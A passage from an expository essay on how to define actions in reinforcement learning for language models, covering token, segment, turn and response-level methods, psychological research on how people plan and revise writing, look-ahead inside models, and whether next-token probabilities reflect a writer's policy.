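Chai and colleagues tested this with PPO, treating blocks of 3, 5 or 10 tokens, or the whole response, as one "macro action". All four settings reached higher reward-model scores than ordinary PPO. Blocks of 10 scored best for dialogue. The whole response scored best for summarization, which fits the earlier finding that a learned prefix baseline added little on that task. GPT-4, judging the summaries on several qualities, rated those from blocks of 5 highest. Human raters preferred summaries from macro-action training to those from ordinary PPO in 74% of comparisons for a 2-billion-parameter model and 69% for a 7-billion-parameter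 one, though each figure is based on only 50 examples.

Parser-derived phrases of up to five tokens and blocks that end where the next token would be surprising both beat ordinary PPO, but blocks of fixed or random length earned higher rewards than either. A block that cuts through words and phrases at arbitrary points is hard to defend as an action by any of the three criteria. The benefit therefore probably comes from having fewer values to estimate over a shorter sequence of decisions, not from finding the natural units of text.

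### A segment-level method

Other methods use segments mainly for importance ratios, which compare the probability of a text under the current policy with its probability under the policy that generated it. GRPO computes one ratio per token, while Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) computes one per response. Lai-Dang and Shin (2026), in *HISPO*, compute one per segment:

1. The program samples eight solutions to a math problem, and a checker scores each one 1 or 0. A solution's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
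2. At each token, the program records the entropy of the next-token distribution, a measure of the model's uncertainty, and smooths the resulting curve.
3. It places boundaries at high peaks of the curve, at least about 64 tokens apart.
4. It divides the solution's advantage among the segments, with larger shares for more uncertain ones. Two segments with average entropies of 1.0 and 0.5 get 62% and 38%.
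5. It gives all tokens in a segment the same importance ratio, the geometric mean of their individual ratios, and clips it to a narrow range around 1. Two tokens with ratios of 1.2 and 0.9 would both get 1.04.

If a solution is wrong, all of its segments get a negative advantage, including the correct ones. The method changes how strongly training acts on each segment but does not identify which segment caused the error. Because the shares differ, the update is no longer the plain REINFORCE gradient, even when the samples are fresh.

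Lai-Dang and Shin trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 7,500 competition problems and compared the method with GSPO, GRPO and a variant of GRPO. On all six math benchmarks, their model had the highest estimated chance of solving a problem at least once in eight attempts, with an average lead of 1.96 percentage points over the best competitor, GSPO. When they sampled new answers from the same two models, the lead was 1.31 points, with a 95% interval from −1.41 to 4.15. They did not compare entropy peaks with random or evenly spaced boundaries, although the results of Chai and colleagues make that the most useful comparison to add. They caution that their results don't show that the peaks mark units of reasoning.

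*SSPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a sentence-level formulation. It splits solutions at line breaks and computes one ratio per piece. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this raised the average score on five math benchmarks from 44.4 with GSPO to 45.5. A second change, which adjusts the clipping range to each piece's entropy, raised it to 46.7. Most of the first gain came from a single benchmark of 83 problems, and the scores are the best from evaluations run every ten training steps, so the evidence that splitting at line breaks helps is weak.

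### Why an agent's episode is not one action

Merging the tokens of a reply into one action is harmless because nothing unexpected happens between them. This no longer holds when a tool or a user can respond during the episode.

Suppose a model must report the result of a coin toss and can look it up with one tool call, which returns "heads" or "tails" with equal probability. If the model has to fix all of its text in advance, for example "look it up, then answer heads", it will be right half the time. If it chooses its answer after reading the tool's output, it can always be right. Merging the tool call and the answer into one action therefore lowers the best possible expected reward from 1 to 0.5.

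A full contingency plan, such as "look it up and repeat the result", is a policy for the sequential problem, even if we treat it as a single bandit action. It needs a continuation for each of the countless pages a search engine could return, and one episode tests only one of those continuations.

In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment, Zhang (2026) models a single response as a token-level decision process and an agent's episode as a turn-level one. In the turn-level process, the environment's responses are random and the agent sees only part of the environment's state. Episodes typically last from 10 to more than 100 turns, and in one software-engineering setup they averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

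Developers can still use an update that looks like the bandit's. The log-probability of an episode is a sum of terms for the model's tokens and terms for the environment's responses. The environment's terms don't depend on the model's parameters, so they drop out of the gradient, and weighting every token the model wrote by the final reward remains valid. In practice, though, as Zhang points out, a wrong tool call at turn 3 then gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it.

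Another way to keep the bandit formulation is to treat each reply in a conversation as a separate problem. A clarifying question might score worse than a direct answer when rated on its own, even though it leads to a better conversation. Maximizing each reply's own score amounts to a discount factor of 0 between turns, which ignores that benefit. Knox and colleagues object that developers of multi-turn chat models made this choice without explaining it, although it would do less harm if raters already considered a reply's later effects.

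### A turn-level method

Unlike segments, turns have clear boundaries. In *Workflow-R1*, Kong, Qu and colleagues (2026) treat a model's thought and the tool call that follows it as one unit, because the tool's output shapes the next thought. They argue that a single token is too small a unit, because a thought and the call it leads to belong together, and that the whole interaction is too large, because it hides which decisions were good. Their algorithm only partly solves the second problem. It computes a separate importance ratio for each turn but gives every turn in an episode the same advantage, so a useless search gets as much credit as a decisive one.

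Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, do give turns different credit. In one training run of a search agent, they found that differences between turns accounted for a median of 89.5% of the variation in a value network's estimates within an episode. That is what one would expect if most of the news arrives with the search results. Their method works as follows, for an episode of three turns:

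1. The value network estimates the value of every prefix. Suppose it gives 0.4 at the start of the first turn, 0.7 at the start of the second and 0.3 at the start of the third, and the agent then succeeds, for a reward of 1.
2. Each turn's contribution is the change in value from its start to the start of the next turn, or to the final reward. The contributions are 0.3, −0.4 and 0.7.
3. Each turn's advantage is its contribution plus 0.8 times the advantage of the next turn. Working backwards, this gives 0.7 for the third turn, −0.4 + 0.56 = 0.16 for the second and about 0.43 for the first.
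4. Changes in value within a turn raise the advantage of some tokens and lower that of others, while the turn's average stays fixed. If the second turn had two tokens, they might get 0.26 and 0.06.
5. The importance ratio is the product of the token ratios over the whole turn, and it scales the gradient of each token in that turn.

The second turn's contribution includes luck. The value may have fallen because the agent searched for the wrong thing or because a sensible search happened to return nothing useful, and we can't tell which from one episode.

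The table shows how often a 4-billion-parameter model solved tasks from BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of questions that require a lot of searching.

| Training method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| PPO, with tokens as actions | 40.9% |
| Best competing method | 43.8% |
| Turn-level method without step 4 | 41.8% |
| Turn-level method with one importance ratio per token | 45.7% |
| Full turn-level method | 48.1% |

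Ren and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the one-point gap between PPO and the version without step 4 means little. The drop of more than six points from removing step 4 is harder to dismiss, and a similar drop appeared on GAIA, another benchmark. So distinguishing between the tokens inside a turn seems to help even when the turn is clearly the action that the environment responds to. Ren and colleagues also prove that the turn and token descriptions give every policy the same expected reward, provided that nothing is discounted and the stopping rules match, so using both units is consistent.

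### Text diffusion models

The token MDP describes a model that writes from left to right, which text diffusion models don't do. Training replaces random tokens in a text with a mask symbol and teaches the model to predict them from the rest. To write, the model starts with a response that is all masks and fills them in over several rounds, using the context on both sides. It might settle the tenth token before the third. The probability of the third token given only the first two is then either undefined or takes a lot of compute to calculate, so the usual token-level action is missing. The finished response still gets a score, so the whole response is a natural first choice of action.

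But the whole response's log-probability is also intractable. In *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*, Ou, Han and colleagues (2025) replace it with the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which is never higher than the true log-probability. To estimate the ELBO, a program masks random parts of the response, measures how well the model predicts them, and takes a weighted average. The ELBO is a sum with one term per token, and earlier methods used each term as if it were the log-probability of a next token. Ou and colleagues object that only the full sum is a bound and that a single term is not a conditional probability.

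Their method treats the whole response as one action and computes its importance ratio from the difference between the ELBOs of the current and old policies. They found the ratio unusable until they divided this difference by the response's length, so the number of tokens still matters even though the token is no longer the action. If 256 tokens each contribute 0.1 to the difference, the undivided ratio is $e^{25.6}$, or about 130 billion, while the divided one is $e^{0.1}$, or about 1.11.

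They compared four versions on Sudoku puzzles, each pairing token-level or response-level actions with either the ELBO or a cruder "mean-field" estimate, which predicts each token from the prompt alone. Both mean-field versions learned little. The token-level version with the ELBO improved at first and then collapsed. Only the response-level version with the ELBO learned quickly and remained stable.

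The full method raised the Sudoku accuracy of LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model, from 15.7% to 86.0%, while the best earlier method reached 23.1%. On Countdown, a number puzzle, the full method reached 81.0%, against 48.3% for the best earlier method. The gains in mathematics were much smaller, with 82.0% against 80.1% on grade-school problems. An earlier token-level method that used the mean-field estimate raised the Sudoku accuracy of a second model, Dream, from 8.5% to 61.7%, and the full method reached 71.8%. Token-level training can therefore work for diffusion models, and the large advantage of the response-level version may be specific to puzzles in which every entry constrains the others. A multi-step formulation is also possible, in which each round of filling in masks is an action and the half-finished text is the state, but Ou and colleagues think existing methods of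 this kind require too much computation.

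## The units in which people plan and write

Developers choose blocks, segments and turns as actions because training works well with them. Psychologists have studied whether people write in units like these by asking writers to think aloud, recording every keystroke, and timing how long speakers take to begin a sentence. Their results suggest that people make decisions about units of several sizes at once, often in a different order from the words on the page.

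### Goals above the level of the word

In 1980, the psychologist John R. Hayes and the writing researcher Linda Flower published a model of writing that drew on recordings of people thinking aloud as they wrote. The model divides writing into planning, translating (turning ideas into sentences) and reviewing. In one task, writers had to describe their jobs for readers of *Seventeen*, a magazine for teenage girls. One expert wrote nothing for the first 160 seconds. During that time, the recording has the writer calling the task impossible, picturing a younger self as the reader, and looking for an opening that would hold that reader's attention.

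Flower and Hayes also recorded nine people and classified each new idea by what had prompted it. Four experienced writers produced 60% of their ideas in response to the wider problem, including the reader, the purpose of the text and the impression they wanted to make. The others, who had come to a writing center for help with organization and coherence, produced 28% of their ideas this way and the rest in response to the topic alone or a passing association.

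The recordings fell into episodes of sustained concentration. In three recordings analyzed in detail, episodes lasted from 7 seconds to 12 minutes and averaged 1 minute 45 seconds and about ten clauses. To check that the episodes were real, Flower and Hayes had four judges who knew the recordings well mark the boundaries. At least two judges agreed on 70% of the 248 boundaries, against 20% expected by chance. An episode usually served one goal but could cover several topics and cross paragraph breaks, so splitting the finished text into paragraphs would not recover the episodes.

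These samples are very small, and thinking aloud captures only what writers notice, which leaves out most of how they form a sentence. But the recordings show that writers at least sometimes have goals that span much more than a word.

Some of those goals closely resemble options, the multi-step actions that Sutton and colleagues defined. Each entry in one expert's outline grew into an average of about 55 words, or two and a half sentences. The entry "snapper line", for example, became a 53-word conclusion. Flower and Hayes describe turning an outline into text as a loop. The writer takes the next entry, proposes part of a sentence, judges it and adds it to the end of the text so far. After each sentence, the writer checks whether the entry is finished and, if so, moves on. In terms of options, the entry selects a policy and the check is the policy's termination condition.

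The match fails when writing a sentence changes the goal. One writer began a sentence meaning to say that beginners' biggest mistake is writing down whatever comes to mind, but by the end of it the mistake had become failing to look ahead. Another noticed after 40 minutes that the essay's original aim had disappeared. None of the writers kept exactly to the order of topics in their plans. An agent that interrupts an option for a better one still uses the same reward to judge which is better, whereas these writers were also changing their minds about what would count as a good text.

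Writers differ in how much of this structure their texts need. Hayes (2012), in *Modeling and Remodeling Writing*, describes three ways in which children write about a topic. In the simplest, the last comment can become the next topic, as in "I like my dog, my dog chases cats, cats sleep a lot." In the second, every sentence returns to the same topic. The third allows subtopics, so a text about dinosaurs can turn to Triceratops and then come back. This requires a stack, a list of unfinished topics from which the writer always resumes the most recent. When raters classified essays from grades 1 to 9, the third kind was the most common after sixth grade. Hayes also wrote a working program for each method, which shows that these mechanisms can produce such texts but not that children use them.

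As an account of how people decide, the response bandit treats an essay as a single choice made on reading the assignment, so it cannot represent goals that change during writing. The token MDP allows for change at every word, but its state contains only the assignment and the text so far, so it omits any goal the writer has not written down. Sometimes a reader can infer the goal from the text, as when a paragraph on Triceratops follows an introduction in which the writer promised to cover three dinosaurs. In the first 160 seconds, however, the expert wrote nothing from which a reader could infer the goal.

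### Bursts and pauses

Kaufer, Hayes and Flower reported in 1986 that adults compose in bursts of about nine words, separated by pauses, usually defined as gaps of at least two seconds. In 2001, Chenoweth and Hayes found shorter bursts and more frequent pauses when people wrote in a second language, which suggests that burst length depends on how easily the writer finds words.

Think-aloud recordings of twelve adults, six of them professionals, point to a similar size. The writers proposed parts of sentences averaging 9.3 words, with 2.8 parts per sentence, and kept about three quarters of the words they proposed. Professionals tended to propose longer parts. Judges ranked the essays of the four professionals with the longest parts first to fourth out of twelve, and those of the other two, who proposed shorter parts, ninth and tenth. Practice may let writers handle language in larger units,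 as experienced chess players see groups of pieces where beginners see each one separately, but a sample of twelve is too small to establish this.

A burst could be treated as the natural action, in which the writer plans nine words during a pause and then types them. Nine words are about 12 tokens, close to one of the block sizes that worked well for Chai and colleagues. This match is probably a coincidence, because arbitrary blocks did better in their work than grammatical phrases.

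A more serious problem is that most planning may not happen during pauses. *Typing in tandem* (Roeser, Conijn and colleagues, 2025) compared two accounts of planning using six sets of keystroke data from children and adults, some writing in a second language. In the serial account, a writer plans during a pause and then types the result. In the parallel account, the writer normally plans the next words while typing the current ones, and hesitates only if the next words are not ready in time.

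The two accounts predict different gaps between keystrokes. Suppose that before a new sentence a writer needs 400 milliseconds to settle what to say, 300 to find the first word, 100 to recall its spelling and 150 to move a finger. If these steps happen one after another, the gap is 950 milliseconds. If the first three are complete before the previous sentence ends, it is only 150. The parallel account therefore predicts a mixture of two kinds of gap:

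$$f(t) = (1-\theta)\, f_{\text{fluent}}(t) + \theta\, f_{\text{hesitant}}(t)$$

Here $f(t)$ is the distribution of gaps, and $\theta$ is the share of hesitations. A harder passage may raise $\theta$ without slowing the fluent keystrokes. The mean gap does not show this, because it combines hesitations with fluent keystrokes. If half of the gaps last 150 milliseconds and half last 1,850, the mean is one second, even though no gap lasts one second.

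The mixture model predicted the data better in all six sets. When writers did hesitate, they paused longer before sentences than before words, which fits the idea that larger units need more planning. But Roeser and Torrance report in *Flow in mind, flow in fingers* that about half of the gaps at word and sentence boundaries lasted only around 150 milliseconds, whereas people take about a second to start typing even a single noun in response to a stimulus. They also criticize the two-second threshold because it ignores typing skill and where the pause occurs. A slow typist's ordinary rhythm can look like hesitation, while a fast typist can hesitate for one second without ending a burst.

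A short gap between sentences leaves little time for planning, so the writer seems more likely to have planned the next sentence while typing. The writer could instead have planned it during an earlier pause and kept it in memory, but doing that for half of all sentences would be demanding. If writers do plan while typing, a burst ends when planning falls behind typing, and its edges don't mark the boundaries between decisions.

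This only partly supports the token MDP. Writers keep making decisions as they write, so a model in which the whole response is chosen in advance describes them poorly. But while typing one word, writers are often deciding on later words, so the word they type and the decision they make belong to different positions in the text.

### How far ahead speakers plan

Speech is easier to time than writing because a speaker cannot silently delete a false start. Many theories hold that speech is incremental, meaning that people start talking as soon as the first word or so is ready and plan the rest as they go. Ferreira and Swets (2002), in *How Incremental Is Language Production?*, tested this by showing 96 students sums such as 21 + 26. One group answered with the number alone, another said "forty-seven is the answer", and a third said "the answer is forty-seven". The third group could have started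 talking at once and done the addition during the first three words.

On sums that needed no carrying, all three groups waited about 2.3 seconds before speaking. They waited longer when either column was harder to add. For the ones column, the wait rose from 2.16 to 2.43 seconds, even though the ones digit came last in the spoken number.

Ferreira and Swets then added time pressure. Another 50 students had to start their answer, always in the form "the answer is forty-seven", before a shrinking bar ran out after two to four seconds. On the same problems, they began after about 0.63 seconds and were still right 96% of the time. They did part of the calculation while speaking, taking 771 milliseconds to say "the answer is" when the ones column was hard and 729 when it was easy. Yet a harder ones column still delayed the first word by 26 milliseconds, so they had prepared some of the end of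 the sentence before starting it. They finished about a second sooner than the students without a deadline, who could also have calculated while speaking but chose to do more of the work first.

If an action is whatever a speaker decides before starting to speak, "the answer is forty-seven" was nearly a single action in the first experiment but several in the second, though the wording was identical. A sum has only one right answer, so the task is little help in understanding how people choose between ways of phrasing an idea, but it shows that people can adjust how far ahead they plan.

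Other experiments also found no fixed unit. Konopka (2011), in *Planning ahead*, notes that measurements of how far ahead people plan range from less than a phrase to a whole clause. People take longer to begin a sentence that opens with two joined nouns, such as "the cat and the dog", than one that opens with a single noun, which suggests that they plan the first phrase in advance. All the earlier evidence for this came from speech, so Roeser, Torrance and Baguley (2019), in *Advance planning in written and spoken sentence production*, had people describe pictures both aloud and in writing. They suggest that both speakers and writers have to plan the grammar of the first phrase before they start, but can find its second noun later.

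How far ahead people plan thus depends on what they are planning. Roeser and Torrance suggest that before starting a sentence, a person might need to have planned its complete proposition, the grammar of its first phrase, its first content word, and the sound of only its first word. The speaker has then made one decision about the whole clause and another about a single word. A hierarchy of actions can represent this better than actions of any one fixed size, provided that its levels run at the same time.

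### Revision and the order of decisions

Unlike speakers, who mostly have to move forward, writers can go back over their words. When the twelve adults in the recordings were building a sentence, they reread it in two thirds of the passages and reread earlier sentences in 8%. Some revision doesn't appear on the page, because writers produce more language than they write down.

The 1980 model listed reviewing as a process separate from planning and translating. Hayes later dropped the separate boxes for planning and revision, arguing that each uses the full writing process. To draft an outline, a writer comes up with ideas, puts them into words and writes them down, as for any other text. Revision is a smaller writing task within the larger one, in which the writer notices a problem, plans a solution, puts it into words and replaces the original text.

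How much text a person considers changing also seems to be a learned choice. First-year college students tend to fix spelling and grammar, while experienced writers also reorganize. Wallace and Hayes gave students eight minutes of instruction on what experienced revisers do, and their revisions improved greatly. This quick effect suggests that the students already had the necessary skills but had taken "revise" to mean correcting sentences.

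Ulasik et al. observe in *Sentence-Centric Modeling* that a finished text is a linear sequence of sentences even when it wasn't written in that order. Three sentences can be written in six orders and produce the same text. If the writer can also delete text, the number of possible writing histories is unlimited. Suppose a writer drafts "The results are clear", adds a paragraph about the next experiment, then finds an error and goes back to insert "not". In the final text, "not" appears before "clear" and before the whole paragraph, although the writer chose it last.

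Revision doesn't fit the token MDP, in which the only action is to add a token at the end. Prefixes in that MDP form a tree, but a writer can reach the same draft by different routes, for example by inserting a word and then deleting it. A decision process for writers could have insertions, deletions and moves as its actions, but its state would need to include the writer's goals as well as the whole draft and the cursor position. Text diffusion models can generate text in a less restricted order, but their rounds of filling in masks don't correspond to a person's reasons for going back.

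The response bandit avoids the conflict because it does not model the order in which a text is written. This is an advantage when the goal is only to compare finished texts, but it also means the bandit cannot describe writing as a process.

### Four kinds of text

The token-level view fits a quick chat message most easily. Someone who types "running late, there in 10" to a friend probably knows the whole meaning at the start and chooses the words while typing, without editing. The writer settles on the words in roughly the order they appear, so a sequence of small actions is a reasonable approximation of the writing. But the friend receives the message all at once and sends one reply. The sequence-level view describes that exchange better, and it is compatible with a token-level description of how the message was written.

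In a rhymed couplet, the last word of the second line limits what can come before it. A poet who has ended the first line with "grab it" may choose "rabbit" as the rhyme, then write a second line that leads to it. A hierarchical description fits this process well, with the rhyme as the higher-level choice and the rest of the line as the way to reach it. But a poet who wrote the line without choosing the rhyme first could happen to produce the same words, so the order of the decisions can't be inferred from the text alone.

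Mathematical proofs have a clearer hierarchy than most prose. A lemma, a smaller result that helps to prove the main one, is a good candidate for an option because it has a purpose and a definite point at which it is complete. If the author uses a proof checker, a program that verifies each step and reports what remains to be proved, even a single step gets a response from the environment. However, hierarchical actions can describe the structure of a published proof without describing how the mathematician found it. The proof typically runs from assumptions to conclusion, while the mathematician may have worked backwards from the theorem, discovered late that a lemma was needed, and abandoned several attempts.

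A heavily edited article fits none of the three descriptions. The author may write the conclusion first, cut half of the introduction, and change the main claim after an editor objects, so the tokens in their final order don't correspond to the author's choices. Nor could the author have chosen the whole article at the outset, because some of its arguments didn't exist yet. A fixed hierarchy also fails if the top-level goal changes halfway through. A description of this process would have to include edits, changing goals, and more than one participant, and almost none of that appears in the published text.

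### Look-ahead inside language models

It might seem that a language model must be like the writer of the chat message, since a program draws its tokens from left to right and cannot go back. But emitting tokens one at a time does not imply deciding by tokens. Consider an imaginary writer who always picks the rhyme first, choosing "rabbit" with probability 0.6 and "habit" with probability 0.4. After picking "rabbit", this writer uses the word "like" early in the line 75% of the time, and after picking "habit" only 12.5% of the time. Otherwise the line continues with "a". Writing $z$ for the hidden plan, the probability of the next token is an average over plans:

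$$\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \sum_z p(z \mid x, y_{<t})\, \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}, z)$$

The chance of "like" is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.5. After "like", the chance that the line will end in "rabbit" is 0.45/0.5 = 0.9, and after "a" it is 0.15/0.5 = 0.3. A second writer with no plan could draw "like" or "a" with equal probability and then choose an ending with these chances. Both writers would produce the same lines equally often, so nobody could distinguish them by their output. Researchers therefore have to look inside the network to find out whether a model prepares its rhymes.

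In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic gave the model Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with a line about hunger that ended in "rabbit". The researchers broke the network's internal activity down into features, which are patterns that tend to correspond to recognizable concepts. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had produced any of the second line.

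To test whether an active feature affects what the model writes next, the researchers intervened. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature at the line break, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added a "green" feature, it wrote a line that led up to "green" and didn't rhyme. Across 25 poems, the model ended the line with the added word about 70% of the time. The rest of the line changed to suit the new ending, which is good evidence that the early representation helps shape the words in between.

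Other evidence of look-ahead is weaker. In 2023, Pal, Sun and colleagues showed in *Future Lens* that the internal state at one token of a 6-billion-parameter model contains information about several later tokens. At some layers, they could use that state to match the model's later predictions with more than 48% accuracy. This need not involve anything like planning, since some continuations are nearly automatic, such as "Liberty" after "the Statue of".

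Training on next-token prediction can produce look-ahead because in a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, the computation at each position can use intermediate results from earlier positions. During training, an error in predicting the end of a line therefore also adjusts the computations made at its beginning. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (2024), Wu, Morris and Levine tested the effect of this by training models in which each position learned only from its own prediction. On an artificial task, they found clear evidence that ordinary models compute information early because it will be useful later. The results on natural language better fitted a simpler explanation, that what helps to predict the next token often happens to help with later ones too, although preparation for later tokens increased with model size.

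These findings are compatible. A rhyme is a narrow constraint at a known place, so preparation helps far more with a rhyme than with most sentences. The couplet experiment establishes that one model planned over one line, not that it settles the argument of an essay before writing the first word. Models can plan over longer stretches more visibly by writing an outline or a chain of reasoning before the answer. The outline becomes part of the prefix, much as a person's written notes become part of what Hayes calls the task environment.

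Even when the "rabbit" feature is active, the line can end in another word, because the program still draws each token at random and an unlikely draw can rule out the planned ending. In the example above, the probability of ending in "rabbit" starts at 0.6 and moves to 0.9 or 0.3 after one draw. This probability is the value of the prefix when the reward is 1 for "rabbit" and 0 for anything else. The last word thus depends on draws throughout the line, and some of them affect it much more than others.

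Two people with identical half-finished pages can have quite different endings in mind. A language model, however, computes its internal features, including any hidden plans, from the prefix, so the same parameters and prefix produce the same features, apart from small numerical differences. Adding these features to the state would therefore add no information, and the token MDP still completely describes how the model writes, including any look-ahead.

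## Whether next-token probabilities are a writer's policy

The token MDP can describe how a model writes without describing how the people behind its training text wrote. Yet maximum-likelihood training on human text has the form of behavioral cloning, which suggests that the trained model has copied some writer's policy. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, state this reading formally: the training texts come from running an unknown expert policy in the token MDP. As a claim about people, the reading needs four premises:

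- Each text records a writer's actions.
- Those actions are tokens.
- The writer acted on the visible prefix and nothing else.
- All the texts come from one expert policy.

### The premises one by one

A published article is at best an incomplete record of how it was written, since it hides most of the author's revisions. Some training text had no human author because automated processes generated it, as Andreas (2022) acknowledges in *Language Models as Agent Models*. Publishing seems to be an action too, since an author who posts an article endorses every word of it. But it is a single decision about a complete text, so it supports the sequence-level formulation rather than the token-level one.

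People also don't choose tokens, which can be fragments of words, such as "Mississ". But a model that gets the distribution of token sequences right still gets the distribution of texts right, whatever units the writers had in mind, because a tokenizer converts each text into one sequence of tokens and can convert it back.

The premise about the prefix is harder to defend, because writers act on goals, memories and notes that the prefix doesn't contain. Suppose a teacher preparing an exercise sheet picks two primes, 89 and 97, multiplies them and writes "8,633 = 89 × 97". A model that predicts the line from left to right sees the product first, so it has to factor 8,633 to be sure of the next number. The best possible next-token probabilities therefore require a harder calculation than the teacher's multiplication.

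Corpora also have many authors. In Andreas's account, each text comes from a randomly chosen writer with certain beliefs and desires, who forms an intention that leads to the text. A language model learns a smoothed version of the resulting distribution of texts, which averages over the writers. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) assumes a single expert in its analysis of behavioral cloning, but allows that expert to follow any policy. A theorist can therefore define the expert as whatever policy reproduces the next-token frequencies of the corpus. By the chain rule, such a policy always exists, so the single-expert assumption becomes true by definition and theorems about imitation apply. But this expert is a statistical summary of everyone who contributed, and there may be no person who writes that way.

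### Two writers

Suppose half of all writers always write "aa" and the other half always write "bb". A perfectly trained model gives "a" and "b" a probability of 0.5 each as the first token and then repeats whichever was sampled, so half of its texts are "aa" and half are "bb", as in the corpus. But no writer chose the first token at random. The 0.5 measures how uncertain a reader would be, before seeing the first token, about which kind of writer produced the text. A model can therefore reproduce the distribution of whole texts exactly even though its per-token policy is not the policy of any individual writer.

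Game theorists have long known that these two kinds of randomness can produce the same behavior. A mixed strategy picks a complete plan at random at the start and then follows it without further randomness (Main and Randour, 2022, *Different strokes in randomised strategies*). A behavioural strategy picks each action at random as the game goes on. A population of writers with fixed habits resembles a mixed strategy, and a program that samples tokens uses a behavioural one. By Kuhn's theorem, every strategy of either kind has an equivalent of the other kind, provided the player remembers all earlier observations and actions.

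A language model meets this condition as long as the whole text fits in its context window. If it could not access the first token when generating the second, it would assign "a" and "b" a probability of 0.5 each for the second token as well. It would then produce "aa", "ab", "ba" and "bb" equally often, and half of its texts would not appear in the corpus.

The strategies are equivalent only in what they produce, so drawing conclusions about a writer from the per-token probabilities is risky. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that a single agent in a Markov decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy. A rational expert who chose "a" and "b" with equal probability would have to be indifferent between them. Someone who took the model's 0.5 for an expert's policy would conclude that the writers don't care which letter comes first, even if every one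 of them had a strong preference.

Andreas ran a larger version of this example with a simulated encyclopedia. It had equal numbers of three types of author: those who believed one set of statements, those who believed another set, and those who believed both, even where the sets contradicted each other. Each of 10,000 articles listed ten statements by a single author, without naming the author's type. A small model trained on these articles then generated new ones, of which 31% fitted the first type, 33% the second and 36% only the third, close to the equal shares in the original. A simple classifier could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the model's internal state at the fifth token. The type is not fixed when the model starts an article, but is determined by the tokens it randomly samples.

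In the two-writer example, the model can be described as containing both writers' policies and settling on one after the first token. Once it has written "a", it continues exactly as an "aa" writer would, but its probabilities for the first token match neither writer's policy. In real text, a prefix rarely identifies its author completely, so the probabilities for later tokens also blend the habits of several people.

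A model trained on a blend of writers can do better than any of them. Suppose three writers answer three questions, and each gets a different one wrong. On every question, a model trained on their answers gives the correct one a probability of 2/3. If the program always picks the most probable answer, it gets all three right, while each writer got two. *Transcendence* (2024) proves a general version of this result. Lowering the sampling temperature makes likely tokens likelier, which acts like a majority vote among the writers, but sampling from the learned distribution unchanged cannot beat the best of them. A program that uses this vote no longer imitates the writers exactly. If 60% of them wrote "aa", a program that always picked the most probable token would never write "bb".

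### A guess that counts as an observation

In the two-writer example, the hidden variable is the writer's identity, and nothing outside the text depends on it. The case is different when the writer has seen something that the model has not. Suppose half of all wells contain lead, and a technician tests each well and reports the correct result 95% of the time. A model trained on these reports, but not on the measurements, will call a new well "contaminated" with probability 0.5. If it does, the rest of its text will read as if the well had a 95% chance of containing lead, because 95% of the wells with that report in the corpus did.

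Now a user adds that a second test, which is right 80% of the time, found no lead. The model's earlier report was a coin toss, so it gave no information about the well. The odds of lead should therefore start at 1 to 1, and the second result should divide them by 4, giving a probability of 20%. If the model's report is counted as evidence, the odds instead start at 19 to 1 and fall only to 4.75 to 1, or 83%.

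*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this self-delusion. In its simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows the prize's location always opens the right box. A model trained on the expert's choices and their outcomes, but not on the prize's location, opens each box with probability 0.5. It then predicts the prize with certainty, whichever box it opened.

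Their explanation is that the model conditions on its own action when it should treat the action as an intervention. Let $h$ be the hidden fact, $a$ the action and $o$ what the agent observes afterwards. The two updates are:

$$P(h \mid a, o) \propto P(o \mid h, a)\, P(a \mid h)\, P(h)$$

$$P(h \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(o \mid h, a)\, P(h)$$

The first is correct for someone who watches the expert. The expert knew $h$, so the choice of $a$ is evidence about $h$, and the factor $P(a \mid h)$ accounts for it. The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$ means that the action came from somewhere else and did not depend on $h$, so the factor drops out and the agent learns about $h$ only from what happens after the action. In the well example, the factor is 0.95 if there is lead and 0.05 if there is none, and the ratio of the two is the unjustified 19 to 1.

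Ortega and colleagues also simulated a gambler with five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Machine 1 was the best in every run, and each run lasted twenty rounds. The three runs that conditioned on past actions settled mainly on machines 3, 1 and 2 respectively. The three that treated past actions as interventions tried more machines at first, but all ended up mainly on machine 1.

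Failures don't correct the mistake. If the program treats a pull as the expert's, the pull multiplies the odds that the machine is the best one, relative to any other machine, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. A failure to pay out should divide those odds by 3, since it happens 25% of the time on the best machine and 75% of the time on the others. A failed pull therefore doubles the odds, which makes the program more confident in the machine that failed.

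Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, varied the noise in a similar problem with five options. They compared off-policy learners, which learn only from recordings of the expert, with on-policy learners, which also learn from the results of their own actions. After 2,000 steps, the on-policy learner matched the expert whenever the feedback contained any information. The off-policy learner also matched the expert in some settings, but a small change in the noise could make it pick an option at random and repeat it forever, so that it was right one time in five.

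A less reliable expert was easier to imitate, which fits the calculation above. If the expert chose the best machine only 40% of the time and each of the others 15%, a pull would multiply the odds by 2.67, but a failed pull would multiply them by 0.89 overall. Repeated failures would then slowly lower the odds for a machine, as they should.

This doesn't mean a model should treat all its own tokens as interventions. If the model in the two-writer example did so, it would still assign equal probability to both kinds of writer after writing "a", and half of its texts would be "ab" or "ba". Conditioning on its own tokens makes its texts coherent. The two-writer example differs from the well example because the lead was in the well before anyone wrote about it, whereas nothing determined which writer the model would imitate until it wrote "a". Ortega and colleagues similarly point out that if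 opening a box determined where the prize was, conditioning and intervening would give the same answer.

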